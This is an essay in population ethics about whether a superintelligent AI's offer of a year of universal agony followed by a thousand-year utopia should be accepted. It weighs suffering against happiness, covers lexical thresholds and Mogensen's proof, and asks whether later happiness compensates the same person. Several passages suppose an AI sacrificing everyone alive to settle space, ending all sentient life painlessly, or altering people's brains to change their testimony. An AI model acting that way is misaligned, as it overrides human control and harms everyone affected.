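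Ord suggests separating that priority from a concern with suffering as such by asking whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the happiness was probably moved at least partly by concern for the worse off. In the base case, everyone suffers and benefits equally, so this concern gives no reason to favour one person over another.

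Woodard tries to avoid questions about duty by imagining a matched pleasure and pain added to a life, such as half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of equally intense cold, and asking whether the life is better or worse for it. He can't reach a confident answer. He also suspects that when he judges the two to be equally intense, he may really be judging how good and bad they are. Since even these short experiences are hard to compare, we should not expect much precision about a year of agony.

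Tomasik imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and bliss matched as closely as possible. It seems obvious to him that nobody should press it. But anyone with an exchange rate above 2 for experiences of equal intensity would refuse, and someone with a rate of 3 could refuse and still accept the base case. Tomasik's own view is much stronger, since he doubts that anything can compensate for extreme torture.

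Tomasik's critics can say that evolution has biased him. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes the idea that the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering may be equally intense, and that we might give them equal weight if we knew both extremes. Tomasik accepts that his concern with suffering probably has a biological origin, and that a mind could in theory enjoy something as intensely as people suffer under torture. He still thinks that preventing the torture would be more urgent. Vinding (2020) goes further in *Suffering and happiness* and asks whether suffering and happiness might be orthogonal, like distances north and east, in which case more of one would not cancel any of the other.

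A more moderate view gives extra weight only to intense pain. Hurka describes a view on which relieving one person's intense pain is more important than relieving two people of pains just over half as intense. Mayerfeld likewise thinks the urgency of preventing suffering rises faster than the suffering's intensity. If badness rises with the square of intensity, for example, a pain of 10 counts as 100, while two pains of 5.5 total only 60.5. Two years at half the intensity would then be half as bad as one year at full intensity, so a well-meaning AI should make the transition longer and milder if it can.

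### Whether creating happy people counts

The largest number in the table depends on people who do not yet exist. If 10²⁵ new minds, the estimate for a single star, are very happy for 1,000 years each, the utopia contains 10²⁸ happy person-years. Someone with an exchange rate of a billion happy years to one year of suffering should then accept the offer, even if the transition lasted a million years. Almost any finite exchange rate gives the same answer at this scale, so the decision depends on whether to count the new minds.

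Tomasik doubts that creating happy people is urgent, since people who never exist are not sad about it. They would be glad to be alive if someone created them, but a machine that wanted only paperclips would also be glad if someone filled the universe with paperclips, and he does not think that is a reason to do it. He sometimes feels that creating new minds with wonderful lives would be good, but he doesn't think the universe needs them in the way that a person in torment needs help.

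The obvious reply is that if creating a miserable person is bad, creating a happy one should be good. Both acts affect someone who would not otherwise have existed, so it seems arbitrary to count only one of them. Those who agree with Tomasik can answer that misery harms the person who suffers it, but nobody is deprived when a happy person is never created. Whether this difference justifies counting only the misery is one of the main disputes in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

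Other views fall between these two. Ord, who does not hold them, mentions presentism, on which only people alive now count, and critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life adds value only if its well-being exceeds a set level. A very happy life of 1,000 years would exceed most levels anyone would propose, so only presentism is likely to remove the new minds from the calculation.

If new people do not count, the break-even rate in the base case is still 1,000, because the thousand years go to people who are already alive and would lose them by refusing. But if an AI sacrifices everyone now alive to settle space sooner, only new people benefit, so no benefit counts in favor of the sacrifice.

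The offer looks worse still to someone who thinks that creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is not good. Suppose the utopia adds 10²⁵ minds and one in a trillion of them suffers extremely for a single year. That is 10 trillion person-years of suffering, more than the 8 trillion happy person-years the original population enjoys, so the outcome is bad even if one happy year makes up for one year of extreme suffering. A person with this view should want the AI to create no new minds unless it can ensure that practically none of them will suffer.

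## Whether some suffering is too bad to be outweighed

Every calculation so far has used an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, but some people think extreme suffering doesn't have one. On the lexical threshold view, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some severity, although happiness can still make up for headaches, boredom and most other ordinary troubles. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which every word that begins with A comes before every word that begins with B, whatever letters follow. Similarly, on this view, any outcome without extreme suffering is better than any outcome with it, whatever else they contain.

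Strict negative utilitarians go further and think that only reducing suffering matters, so a paradise that required one person to suffer a pinprick would be worse than no paradise. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point by point critique of why I'm not a negative utilitarian*, a reply to Toby Ord, lists academics who have held views of this kind, including J. W. N. Watkins and Thomas Metzinger. If the AI's transition consisted of a year of mild toothache, a strict negative utilitarian would have to reject the offer, while someone who holds the lexical threshold view could accept it.

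### Two numbers instead of one

Total utilitarianism holds that only consequences make an act right or wrong, that only well-being makes consequences good or bad, that everyone's well-being counts equally, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it, and that we should bring about the largest sum. These claims leave open what kind of quantity we are adding. People usually make the further assumption that every experience has a place on a single number line, with torture far to the left and a day at the beach somewhat to the right.

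We could instead describe each outcome with two totals across people, the person-years of extreme suffering and the balance of everything else. The outcome with fewer person-years of extreme suffering is better, and we compare the second total only if the first is tied. This rule fits all five claims, because it treats everyone equally, adds across people and requires us to choose the best total. Yet under it we should refuse the offer in the base case. Accepting means 8 billion person-years of extreme suffering and refusing is counted as none, so the 8 trillion happy years don't affect the result.

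Some utilitarians will object that the lexical view isn't utilitarian, because utilitarianism holds that enough good can make up for any bad. That is mostly a dispute about the word "utilitarian". The two-number rule shows that the lexical view is consistent, but doesn't give a reason to believe it. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding complains that people who think pleasure can outweigh suffering rarely explain what "outweigh" means or what justifies it. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the lexical view, which lets pleasure outweigh mild pains, as when an ice cream makes up for a pinprick.

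Defenders of the single number line sometimes appeal to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns people whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: they can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which one they prefer.
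- Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

We can then assign each outcome an ordinary number, such that these people always prefer the gamble with the highest average.

The theorem doesn't apply to the lexical view, which violates continuity. Continuity requires that, at some small enough chance of torture, a gamble between utopia and a lifetime of torture is just as good as an ordinary life. On the lexical view, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture makes the gamble worse than an ordinary life. Rejecting continuity doesn't make someone's choices incoherent. A trader can take money from people who violate transitivity by selling them a circle of swaps that each look like an improvement, but this doesn't work on someone who rejects only continuity.

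Even if continuity held, the theorem would not show that enough happiness outweighs a year of agony. Someone might put a ceiling on the value of happiness, as described earlier, so that no stretch of it is worth more than 200 times one ordinary happy year. If they also think a year of agony is 500 times as bad as an ordinary happy year is good, they will refuse the trade however long the utopia lasts, even though every value they assign is finite.

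### An egoist who lives every life

The main positive argument for the lexical view is a thought experiment. Imagine that you are perfectly rational, know exactly what every experience feels like, and care only about your own pleasure and pain. You will live through every life in the world, so what is best for you is also best for the world by utilitarian standards. Would any amount of happiness afterwards, however long it lasted, be enough for you to accept 70 years of the worst possible torture?

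People who would refuse, and think they would still refuse if ideally rational, have a reason to doubt that happiness can always outweigh suffering. Because no one else is involved, they can't easily dismiss their refusal as squeamishness about using other people. In the base case, this egoist would have to endure far more, living through 8 billion years of agony.

But other people say they would take the deal at once, and it is hard to know how much to trust either answer. We can try to imagine torture by scaling up a burn or a bad night of pain, but we can't picture 10¹⁰⁰ years of bliss, which feels much the same as 10¹⁰ years. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, gives a familiar example: people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A person who refuses 70 years of torture no matter how much bliss would follow may have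 found a real limit to what bliss can outweigh, or may have stopped being able to tell the amounts apart.

The length of the torture matters too. Many people who refuse 70 years would probably accept one second of the same agony for a thousand happy years. Suppose the egoist accepts, enjoys the thousand years, and then gets the same offer again. After about 32 million rounds, the egoist has had a year of agony and 32 billion happy years. An egoist who accepts every round but would refuse a continuous year of agony no matter the reward must think that agony becomes impossible to outweigh only when it goes on long enough. That may be right, since fear and exhaustion build up. But then the threshold depends on duration as well as intensity, and some defenders of the view admit that they don't know what to say about very short moments of agony.

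### Mogensen's proof

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from five premises about whole populations, rather than from what anyone would choose for themselves. Each premise looks plausible on its own. In the table, a tortured life is one of extreme misery overall, and a slightly bad life is one that is not quite worth living.

| Premise | In words |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. |
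| Transitivity | If one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. |
| Separability | Adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. |
| Torture is worse | Some number of tortured lives, say 10 billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. |
| Good lives can be outweighed | However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them makes the world worse overall. |

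The first half of the proof reduces the case of 10 billion tortured lives to the case of one. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad lives. By separability, we can add a tortured life to both sides, so two tortured lives would be no worse than one tortured life plus 1,000 slightly bad lives. We can also add 1,000 slightly bad lives to both sides of the original supposition, so one tortured life plus 1,000 slightly bad lives would be no worse than 2,000 slightly bad lives. By transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 slightly bad lives.

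Repeating this step shows that 10 billion tortured lives are no worse than 10 trillion slightly bad lives. That contradicts the fourth premise, so the supposition was false. The same argument works with a million or a trillion in place of 1,000. Given completeness, one tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

The second half of the argument brings in happiness. Suppose we add any number of blissful lives to the world as it is. By the fifth premise, if we also add enough slightly bad lives, perhaps a quadrillion, the whole addition makes the world worse. But one tortured life is worse than that many slightly bad lives, so by separability, replacing them with the tortured life makes the result worse still. The world was therefore better before we added the blissful lives and the tortured one. Since this holds for any number of blissful lives, no number of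 them can outweigh a single tortured life.

Mogensen does not claim that we should accept this conclusion, and is more interested in what we would have to accept to avoid it. Total utilitarians avoid it by rejecting the fourth premise. If a tortured life is a million times as bad as a slightly bad one, they must say that a population of 10 billion people in lifelong agony is better than one of 10¹⁷ people whose lives fall just short of being worth living. Philosophers call this the reverse repugnant conclusion. Many find it very hard to believe, but Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, whom Mogensen cites, can't see what is repugnant about it.

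Others can reject the fifth premise. One way is to give each life a score for deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for trivial goods, with the deep score taking priority. Suppose that, with the deep score listed first, an excellent life scores (1, 20), a slightly bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−1, −20). A billion slightly bad lives can't outweigh one excellent life, because they don't change the total deep score. But two excellent lives and a tortured one sum to (1, 20), so happiness can outweigh torture. Nebel develops a more sophisticated theory of this kind in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, with a rule that stops tiny differences in deep goods from always settling the comparison.

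The remaining premises are harder to reject, or rejecting them doesn't help much. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have rejected transitivity, but Mogensen can't take that option seriously. Average utilitarians reject separability, which implies that whether you should have a child may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Mogensen finds it plausible that completeness is false, so that for some pairs of populations, neither is better and they aren't equally good. Even then, the second half of the proof still works for a large enough group of tortured lives, so no amount of happiness would outweigh, say, 10 billion of them.

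The fifth premise is probably the weakest. It seems obvious for a vast population of plainly bad lives, but the proof requires it to hold for lives that fall just short of being worth living, where it is much less obvious.

Mogensen's proof is about whole lives. In the base case, each person has a year of agony and then a thousand very happy years, and such a life may well be worth living overall. If so, the base case contains no tortured lives, and Mogensen's conclusion gives even those who accept it no reason to reject the base case. Whether the happy years make up for the bad one within the same life is a separate question. The conclusion would matter a great deal if people could die during the transition, because a child who died at three after a year of agony would have spent a third of their life suffering, with no utopia to make up for it.

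### From torture to dust specks

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. He chose the torture. Most people's first reaction is to choose the dust specks, and the lexical view would explain why they are right.

Bentham's Bulldog defends Yudkowsky's answer with a long series of small steps. Holding someone in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit is torture. Holding 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse still. Continuing down to 110 degrees, about as hot as an unpleasantly hot bath, takes 9,000 steps and ends with 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ bathers. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ unpleasantly hot baths are worse than one person's torture. We could continue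 in the same way to specks of dust.

Someone who holds the lexical view has to reject one of the steps and say that cooling the water by a hundredth of a degree matters more than having 100 times as many victims. Treating intensity and duration differently doesn't avoid the problem. In another version of the argument, Bentham's Bulldog shortens a ten-minute pain by one second at a time, multiplying the victims by 100,000 each time, until each pain lasts one second. He then replaces those pains with ten-minute ones that are very slightly milder. Someone who rejects this argument must say either that shortening the pain by a second matters more than having 100,000 times as many victims, or that a barely detectable drop in intensity matters more than making the pain hundreds of times as long.

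One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog replies that nature is full of thresholds. For example, a single gamma ray can knock an electron loose, while a trillion radio waves can't. The commenter argues that agony uses different nerve fibres and brain circuits from the irritation of a speck of dust, and that no number of weak signals adds up to a strong one. This is good reason to think that pain doesn't rise smoothly with temperature. But the receptors for painful heat begin to fire at around the temperature of a hot bath, so the jump is between warmth and mild pain, whereas the lexical view requires one between severe pain and agony.

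Replying under *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, an essay critical of the view, a defender argued that suffering might get milder at every step and still never leave the extreme range. If you start from 1 and subtract a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, the number keeps falling but never goes below a half. This works only if the steps keep shrinking. The steps in the bath are all the same size, so they do reach 110 degrees. The defender therefore has to claim that a particular hundredth of a degree makes an enormous difference to how the water feels, or to how much the feeling matters. There is no evidence for the first claim, and the critics find the second unbelievable.

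The other side's weakest point is the size of the numbers. As Bentham's Bulldog says, nobody has trustworthy intuitions about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ people. But an argument that relies on a series of 9,000 judgements fails if any one of them is wrong. Someone who is more confident that torture is worse than hot baths than that all 9,000 steps are right can reasonably conclude that at least one step is wrong, without knowing which.

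### Where the threshold lies

If suffering past some threshold is too bad to be outweighed, the view's implications depend on where that threshold is. A low threshold, such as the pain of a broken hip, makes the view nearly the same in practice as negative utilitarianism, because almost any large population will include some people with broken hips. A high threshold, such as the worst torture imaginable, means that a wide range of terrible suffering can still be outweighed.

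*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* gives an example in that range. A blackmailer threatens to push one person just over the threshold unless you make a million people suffer just below it. Under the lexical view, you agree. The blackmailer then asks for another million, and another, and you never have a reason to stop. One reply to the lexical view raises the same problem by comparing two futures. The first contains 70 years of suffering above the threshold, then a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. The second has one hour less of the extreme suffering, but all those humans and pigs spend their lives suffering just below the threshold. The lexical view favours the second future. At least one defender of the view became noticeably less confident in it after considering this case.

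We could try to avoid this by applying the threshold to the total amount of suffering instead of its intensity. A million people just below the threshold would then together exceed it. But once the world's total is near the threshold, stepping on a Lego brick could matter more than the joy of millions. The total would also include suffering in the distant past and in other galaxies, so whether you should accept a pinprick for an ice cream might depend on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago.

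A superintelligence that knew where people put the threshold could redesign the transition so that the suffering stayed just below it but lasted a century instead of a year. The lexical view would then no longer rule out the offer.

Defenders can reply that the exchange rate climbs ever more steeply as suffering approaches the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is at an intensity of 10 and the exchange rate at intensity *s* is 100 ÷ (10 − *s*). At 9 the rate is 100, at 9.9 it is 1,000, and at 9.99 it is 10,000. The base case would break even at 9.9, so the AI would gain nothing by stopping just short of 10. This makes the view less arbitrary, because the rate already rises steeply near the threshold instead of jumping suddenly at it.

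It also makes the threshold less important. Someone whose exchange rate is a billion will refuse the base case as firmly as someone who thinks no rate is high enough, and they will disagree only about far larger utopias. A rate that rises without limit doesn't have to become infinite at any particular point. If it grew with the square of the suffering's intensity, for example, a large enough utopia could still outweigh suffering of any intensity.

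### Small chances of torture

Real choices are almost never between certain torture and certain safety. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways a lexical view might handle this uncertainty and thinks none works.

If avoiding any chance of torture takes priority over everything else, tiny risks dominate every decision. Someone choosing an ice cream flavour would have to pick the one less likely to lead, by some freak chain of events, to torture, and could consider taste only if the risks were exactly equal. If the priority applies only when torture is certain, it will almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

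The third possibility is to forbid any risk of torture above a limit, say one in 1,000, however large the benefits. Suppose an AI proposes two unrelated projects, each with huge benefits and a 0.9 in 1,000 chance of causing torture. Each is acceptable whether or not we approve the other. But if we approve both, the chance that at least one causes torture is about 1.8 in 1,000, which is over the limit. Huemer finds it absurd that two acts could each be right regardless of the other, yet wrong together.

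If we apply the limit to everything a person or a society does, and forbid the second project once we have approved the first, a long enough series of careful acts will always break the rule. Huemer's example is a criminal court that must never knowingly punish the innocent. However high its standard of proof, a court that tries millions of people will almost certainly convict someone innocent, so we would have to abolish the courts to follow the rule.

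Huemer also considers a limit on the risk to each individual. A limit of 10 percent would forbid taking a 10.1 percent risk of torturing one particular person, but it would allow us to divide 10 million people into ten groups and torture one group at random, because nobody's risk exceeds 10 percent. By the same reasoning, an AI could justify putting 800 million randomly chosen people, a tenth of humanity, through the transition.

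Some defenders of the lexical view accept the first option and its consequences. They argue that a one in 10 billion chance of a lifetime of torture, repeated 10 billion times, amounts on average to one lifetime of torture, so we shouldn't treat even one such chance as nothing. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues instead that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. One approach is to ignore risks below some very low level, though its supporters then need a rule for when many negligible risks add up to a serious one. Risk seems a more damaging problem than where the threshold lies, because a vague threshold can still be useful, but people have to take risks every day.

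### Whether the view favours extinction

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with the lexical conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable. If no amount of happiness can outweigh one tortured life, and the future will contain at least one such life, it would seem better if nobody were ever born again. Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people. For the expected number of tortured lives to be less than one, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below 1 in 10²⁸.

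An AI that can build a utopia could presumably also offer a third option, a painless end to all sentient life. On the lexical view alone, this looks better than either accepting the transition or refusing it.

Mogensen gives two reasons why the objection is weaker than it looks. First, the threshold might be so extreme that nobody will ever live a life bad enough to reach it. Second, the conclusion only ranks populations, which doesn't determine what we should do. We might have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the ranking.

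The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* add that someone can hold the lexical view and also think that death, murder and violations of rights are very bad. It might be possible to weigh these against tortured lives even if happiness can't be. The Center also points out that humanity might soon abolish suffering in all sentient life. If so, human extinction could be very bad even on the lexical view, because animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. Even the end of all life might not last, since life could evolve again.

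These last replies work better against an ordinary catastrophe than against a superintelligence, which might be able to end all sentient life painlessly and permanently. Someone who objects to that would have to rely on other values, such as people's wish to go on living. It would be different if everyone freely decided not to have children. The Center suggests that this might be better than continued existence if it prevented vast amounts of unbearable suffering, and many people who would be horrified by the AI's third option might be less sure about this one.

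### Suffering if people refuse

The base case assigns refusal a value of zero. This simplification is minor for most purposes but serious for the lexical view, because people already suffer extremely and would continue to if they refused the offer.

Suppose that refusing the offer would leave 10 million people at any given time suffering as badly as people do in the transition. This number is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one. The extreme suffering would add up to 10 million person-years every year, matching the transition's 8 billion after 800 years and reaching 10 billion after 1,000. If the utopia really had no extreme suffering, accepting the offer would prevent a net 2 billion person-years over those 1,000 years. The two-number rule, which implied refusal in the base case, would then imply acceptance.

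| People suffering extremely at any time | Time until refusal matches the transition |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 8,000 years |
| 10 million | 800 years |
| 100 million | 80 years |

We can't tell from survey answers which row is closest. Vinding mentions that about 200 million people put their quality of life in the worst category of the 2017 World Happiness Report. At that rate the time would be only 40 years, but people can give their lives the lowest rating without being in agony, let alone constant agony.

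The comparison also depends on how long the suffering would continue without the AI. If medicine and politics gradually reduced the 10 million to zero over 200 years, the total would be about 1 billion person-years, and refusal would be much better. Refusal would also be better if humanity died out in 500 years for an unrelated reason. Counting animals could favor acceptance instead. If each of the roughly 70 billion land animals killed for meat each year suffered extremely for just one hour, that would add up to about 8 million animal-years a year. If animal suffering counts as much as human suffering, a utopia that ended this farming would prevent as much suffering in about 1,000 years as the transition caused.

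Counting lives instead of years can reverse the result. If the thousand happy years raise everybody's life above the threshold, the base case contains no tortured lives, while refusal adds one whenever someone dies after a life of unrelieved misery. Someone who takes Mogensen's conclusion seriously and wants as few tortured lives as possible might therefore accept the offer even if the world had only one year left, while someone who counts the agony itself would refuse.

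The lexical view can allow some extreme suffering to prevent more of it, but not to create happiness. Whether to accept the AI's offer can therefore depend on small differences in numbers that people don't know. Over 1,000 years, the two-number rule implies accepting the offer if 8.1 million people at a time would otherwise suffer extremely, and refusing it if the number is 7.9 million, however wonderful the utopia is. Someone who holds this view would want to know how much extreme suffering the AI would prevent, and would find a thousand years of ordinary life without any agony almost as good an offer as a thousand years of bliss.

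## Whether later happiness makes up for suffering in the same life

In the base case, the people who suffer are also the people who benefit. People make small trades of this kind when they visit a dentist. Many think it is fine to pursue the greatest total good within one life but wrong to do so across several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) gives the usual reason, which is that within one life the same person bears the losses and receives the gains.

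Later happiness can compensate for suffering only if the person who suffered survives the transition and is still the same person afterward. According to Shoemaker's *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016), philosophers commonly assume that a benefit can compensate people only for their own burdens. Some philosophers add that the happiness must be connected to the suffering in the right way, not just come after it.

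Philosophers disagree about what makes a survivor the same person as the one who suffered. On the psychological view, the survivor must be linked to the earlier person by overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character, and nobody else may have the same links. On the biological view, the survivor must be the same living organism. The two views almost always give the same answer in ordinary life, but a superintelligence could easily create cases where their answers differ.

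### The non-painless upload

In *The non-painless upload*, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong, a powerful being called Omega tells you that all life on Earth will end tomorrow. If you press a button, Omega will upload your mind, with all your memories up to that moment, to a safe place where you will have company and be effectively immortal. But until the upload is complete, your original mind and body will experience what feels like a thousand years of the most intense agony, which the upload will not remember.

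If "effectively immortal" means a million happy years, the ratio of agony to happiness is 1 to 1,000, as in the base case, but one mind has all the agony and another has all the happiness. On the biological view, you are the one in agony and somebody else is happy. On the psychological view, strictly speaking, you are neither mind, because both continue yours and neither is the only one that does. You would then be making one new person suffer while another lived happily.

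Of the commenters who answered, more would press the button than refuse, though several were unsure. One expected to feel deep regret and enormous gratitude at the same time, each in a separate mind. Another thought regret was too complex an emotion to survive that much pain. A third imagined the survivors creating a holiday to honour their own sacrifice, and admitted that this sounded rather self-serving.

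One commenter who refused remembered childbirth and would do just about anything to avoid a thousand years of labour. This commenter reasoned that people under torture beg for death, so it makes sense to choose death beforehand. Another preferred a painless death even if the upload itself suffered first and then lived for ever, and concluded that the disagreement was about torture, not uploading.

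If an uploaded mind suffers first and then lives happily, the case has the same form as the superintelligence's offer. Anyone who would refuse this trade, and would also refuse it if the happiness went to a different mind, thinks the agony is too much whoever gets the happiness. But someone could accept the first trade and refuse the second because they think the happiness has to reach the mind that suffered.

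### Forgetting, trauma and death

An AI might offer to erase everyone's memory of the transition. Anaesthetists sometimes do something similar. *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics* describes patients who wake during an operation and can feel pain and fear, but can't move or speak because a drug has paralysed them. An anaesthetist who notices can give midazolam or propofol so that the patient forgets. Some patients who remember develop post-traumatic stress disorder, so making them forget may do a lot of good, but it doesn't undo the pain they have already felt.

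In the base case, erasing memories of the agony would spare people nightmares in the utopia but wouldn't reduce the total of 8 billion person-years of agony. It might also make it less clear that the survivors are the same people who suffered. John Locke, who thought that memory makes someone the same person over time, asked how punishing people for acts they can't remember would differ from creating them miserable. By the same reasoning, giving a thousand happy years to someone with no memory of the agony would be no different from creating a happy person. Locke's modern followers avoid this conclusion by counting other links, such as character and intentions, that can survive amnesia.

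It therefore matters how the AI erases the year. It could block the memories and leave the rest of the mind alone, or it could scan every brain just before the transition and restore it to that state afterwards. If it restored the brains, the people in the utopia would continue the minds of those who accepted the offer, but not of those who went through the agony. On the psychological view, restoration is therefore nearly the same as the upload case.

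The base case also assumes that nobody suffers lasting harm, which is hard to believe after a year of agony. If trauma left people half as happy as promised for the whole thousand years, the break-even rate would fall from 1,000 to 500. If it destroyed most of their memories, commitments and character, then on the psychological view the utopia would go to somebody else. Restoring everyone from a scan would cure them completely, but it would also remove the person with a claim to compensation. To compensate the sufferers, the AI would have to heal them more gradually.

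A long utopia weakens the links too. Thomas Reid imagined an old general who remembers his bravery as a young officer but has forgotten stealing apples as a boy, which the officer still remembered. Overlapping chains of links make the general and the boy the same person, and they would also connect someone in the nine-hundredth year of the utopia with someone alive today. But people might care about their future selves only in proportion to the direct links between them. If those links halved every 50 years, a thousand happy years would count as about 72, and the break-even rate would also be about 72. Weaker links seem a better reason to care less about distant happiness than how far away it is in time, though an AI could presumably improve people's memories.

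Later happiness cannot compensate people who die before the utopia begins. If the usual 60 million people died during the year of the transition, spread evenly over it, they would suffer for six months on average and never experience the utopia. Their deaths would lower the break-even rate for humanity as a whole only from 1,000 to about 996, which would barely affect a total utilitarian's judgment. But the happiness of everyone else could justify the agony of those 60 million only if one person's gain can justify another's loss.

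### If only moments matter

On the simplest account of a good life, each moment has some value for the person living it, and the value of the life is the sum, so the order of the moments makes no difference. The AI could put the year of agony at the start or the end, or spread it over the thousand years at about 86 seconds a day. Most people would dread those 86 seconds, which would make many other moments worse, but the sum would include that. Dread aside, a year of agony and a thousand years of happiness still cancel out at an exchange rate of 1,000.

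But if only moments matter, it is hard to see why it should matter whether they belong to the same person. Nobody feels the sum of the agony and the happiness, because the happiness comes after the pain has ended. Total utilitarians can accept this, since they already add up well-being across people. Someone who thinks that one person's joy can't make up for another's torment might conclude that their own later joy can't make up for their own torment either. On both views, the trade is no more acceptable when the people who suffer are the same people who later benefit.

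### Redeeming a bad year

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) argues that adding up how good each moment of a life is doesn't tell us how good the life is. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins in bliss and slides into disaster. Even if the good and bad moments match exactly, most people will think the first life is better. Adding up moments also implies that every bad year in childhood permanently lowers how good a life can become, but people don't read the early chapters of a biography that way.

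In the base case, life does get better over time. But Velleman thinks later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, not that later years count for more. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) explains that the later event affects which judgements of the earlier one are true and which emotions about it are appropriate.

Suppose a politician struggles for years and then either wins high office or wins the lottery and retires. The two endings may bring equal happiness, but the struggles turn out to have been worthwhile only in the first. Similarly, learning from a misfortune redeems it, while learning just as much from an encyclopedia only offsets it.

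The AI's utopia looks more like the lottery win, because people suffer while the AI builds it. The AI might reply that there would be no utopia without the transition, but *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* (Liu 2024) gives an example of why a causal connection is not enough. Ayumi leaves her family to become a songwriter in Los Angeles. Her music fails, but at the coffee shop where she works she meets a man who shares her love of the outdoors, and they are happy together for years. Her sacrifice led to the relationship, but the relationship doesn't redeem it, because she made the sacrifice for music.

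Liu holds that a good event redeems an earlier bad one only if something in the person, such as a lesson or a skill, connects them. The lesson or skill must come from what was bad about the earlier event, and it must either help bring about the good event or be part of what makes it good. For example, a man's stubbornness might ruin his marriage and teach him how to handle conflicts at work. If that lesson later makes his career a success, he redeems the failure of his marriage.

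If an AI ruins the climate by building factories as fast as it can, people's suffering is a side effect of the construction that brings about the utopia, not a cause of the utopia itself. The suffering would be more likely to be redeemed if the survivors built their society on something they had learned from it, such as solidarity. It might also matter whether they volunteered. Liu focuses on mistakes and sacrifices that people make in pursuit of their own goals, and sets aside misfortunes that happen to them. Someone who accepts the offer in order to bring about the utopia makes a sacrifice that achieves its purpose, but someone whose government accepts for them does not.

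On Liu's account, redemption leaves the year of agony as bad as it was at the time, but gives it less weight in the value of the whole life. Suppose the year is as bad as 2,000 happy years are good, and 1,000 happy years follow it. Without redemption, the life falls short of neutral by the value of 1,000 happy years. If redemption halves the weight of the agony, the life breaks even, and if it removes three-quarters, the person comes out 500 happy years ahead. Redemption could change someone's answer to the offer even if the agony hurts just as much and the utopia lasts just as long.

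But even complete redemption only reduces a misfortune's weight to zero. Liu rejects the idea that redemption adds a bonus of its own, because people would then have a reason to create misfortunes just to redeem them later. So an AI can't defend extra suffering by saying it makes a better story.

Velleman assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, and so can't care about its life as a whole. He concludes that its good and bad moments don't add up to anything. On this view, if the transition to utopia harmed cattle, no number of happy years could compensate them. This is hard to accept, because a vet who hurts a cow for a minute to spare it a month of pain surely benefits the cow.

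### Horrors that only the victim's own life can defeat

The philosopher and priest Marilyn McCord Adams, in *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God*, asks how a good God could allow the worst things that happen to people. She calls an evil horrendous if suffering or committing it gives everyone reason to doubt that the person's life could be a great good to them overall. Her examples include slow starvation, the Nazi death camps and the kind of child abuse that Ivan Karamazov describes. A year of extreme suffering would surely meet this definition.

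Adams says that good might overcome such an evil either by balancing it off, which means being great enough to offset it, or by defeating it, which means making it part of a whole that is good, as an ugly patch of colour can belong to a beautiful painting. She thinks God must defeat horrors within the life of each person who takes part in them. A truck driver who accidentally runs over his own child is not comforted to hear that the best possible world required the accident. Cobb and Timpe (2017), in *Disability and the Theodicy of Defeat*, explain that, for Adams, the sufferer must be able to fit the evil into a life story that she herself sees as good and meaningful.

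The base case gives the benefits to the people who suffered, but Adams would still think it fails. She is convinced that no collection of worldly goods can balance off a horror, much less defeat it, and an AI can supply only worldly goods. In her view, only closeness to God is good enough. She mentions the medieval mystic Julian of Norwich, who wrote that God will thank people in heaven for what they suffered, and that this will bring more joy than all human pain could earn.

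Adams mostly asserts that worldly goods are too weak to make up for such suffering, so readers who don't believe in God need not conclude that nothing can make up for the transition. She also gives great weight to how a life seems to the person living it. One of her examples is Ludwig Wittgenstein, who astonished a friend by saying, as he was dying, that his life had been wonderful. If people who had been through the transition said the same after 900 happy years, that would be some evidence against her claim.

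Adams expects that people who see God will no longer wish their worst experiences away. *On Letting Go of Theodicy* describes her as hoping that victims will come to see those experiences as points of contact with a God who also suffered. A superintelligence could make everyone say they no longer wish their suffering away by altering their brains. Their testimony would be evidence that later happiness had made up for their suffering only if the AI had not altered their judgement.

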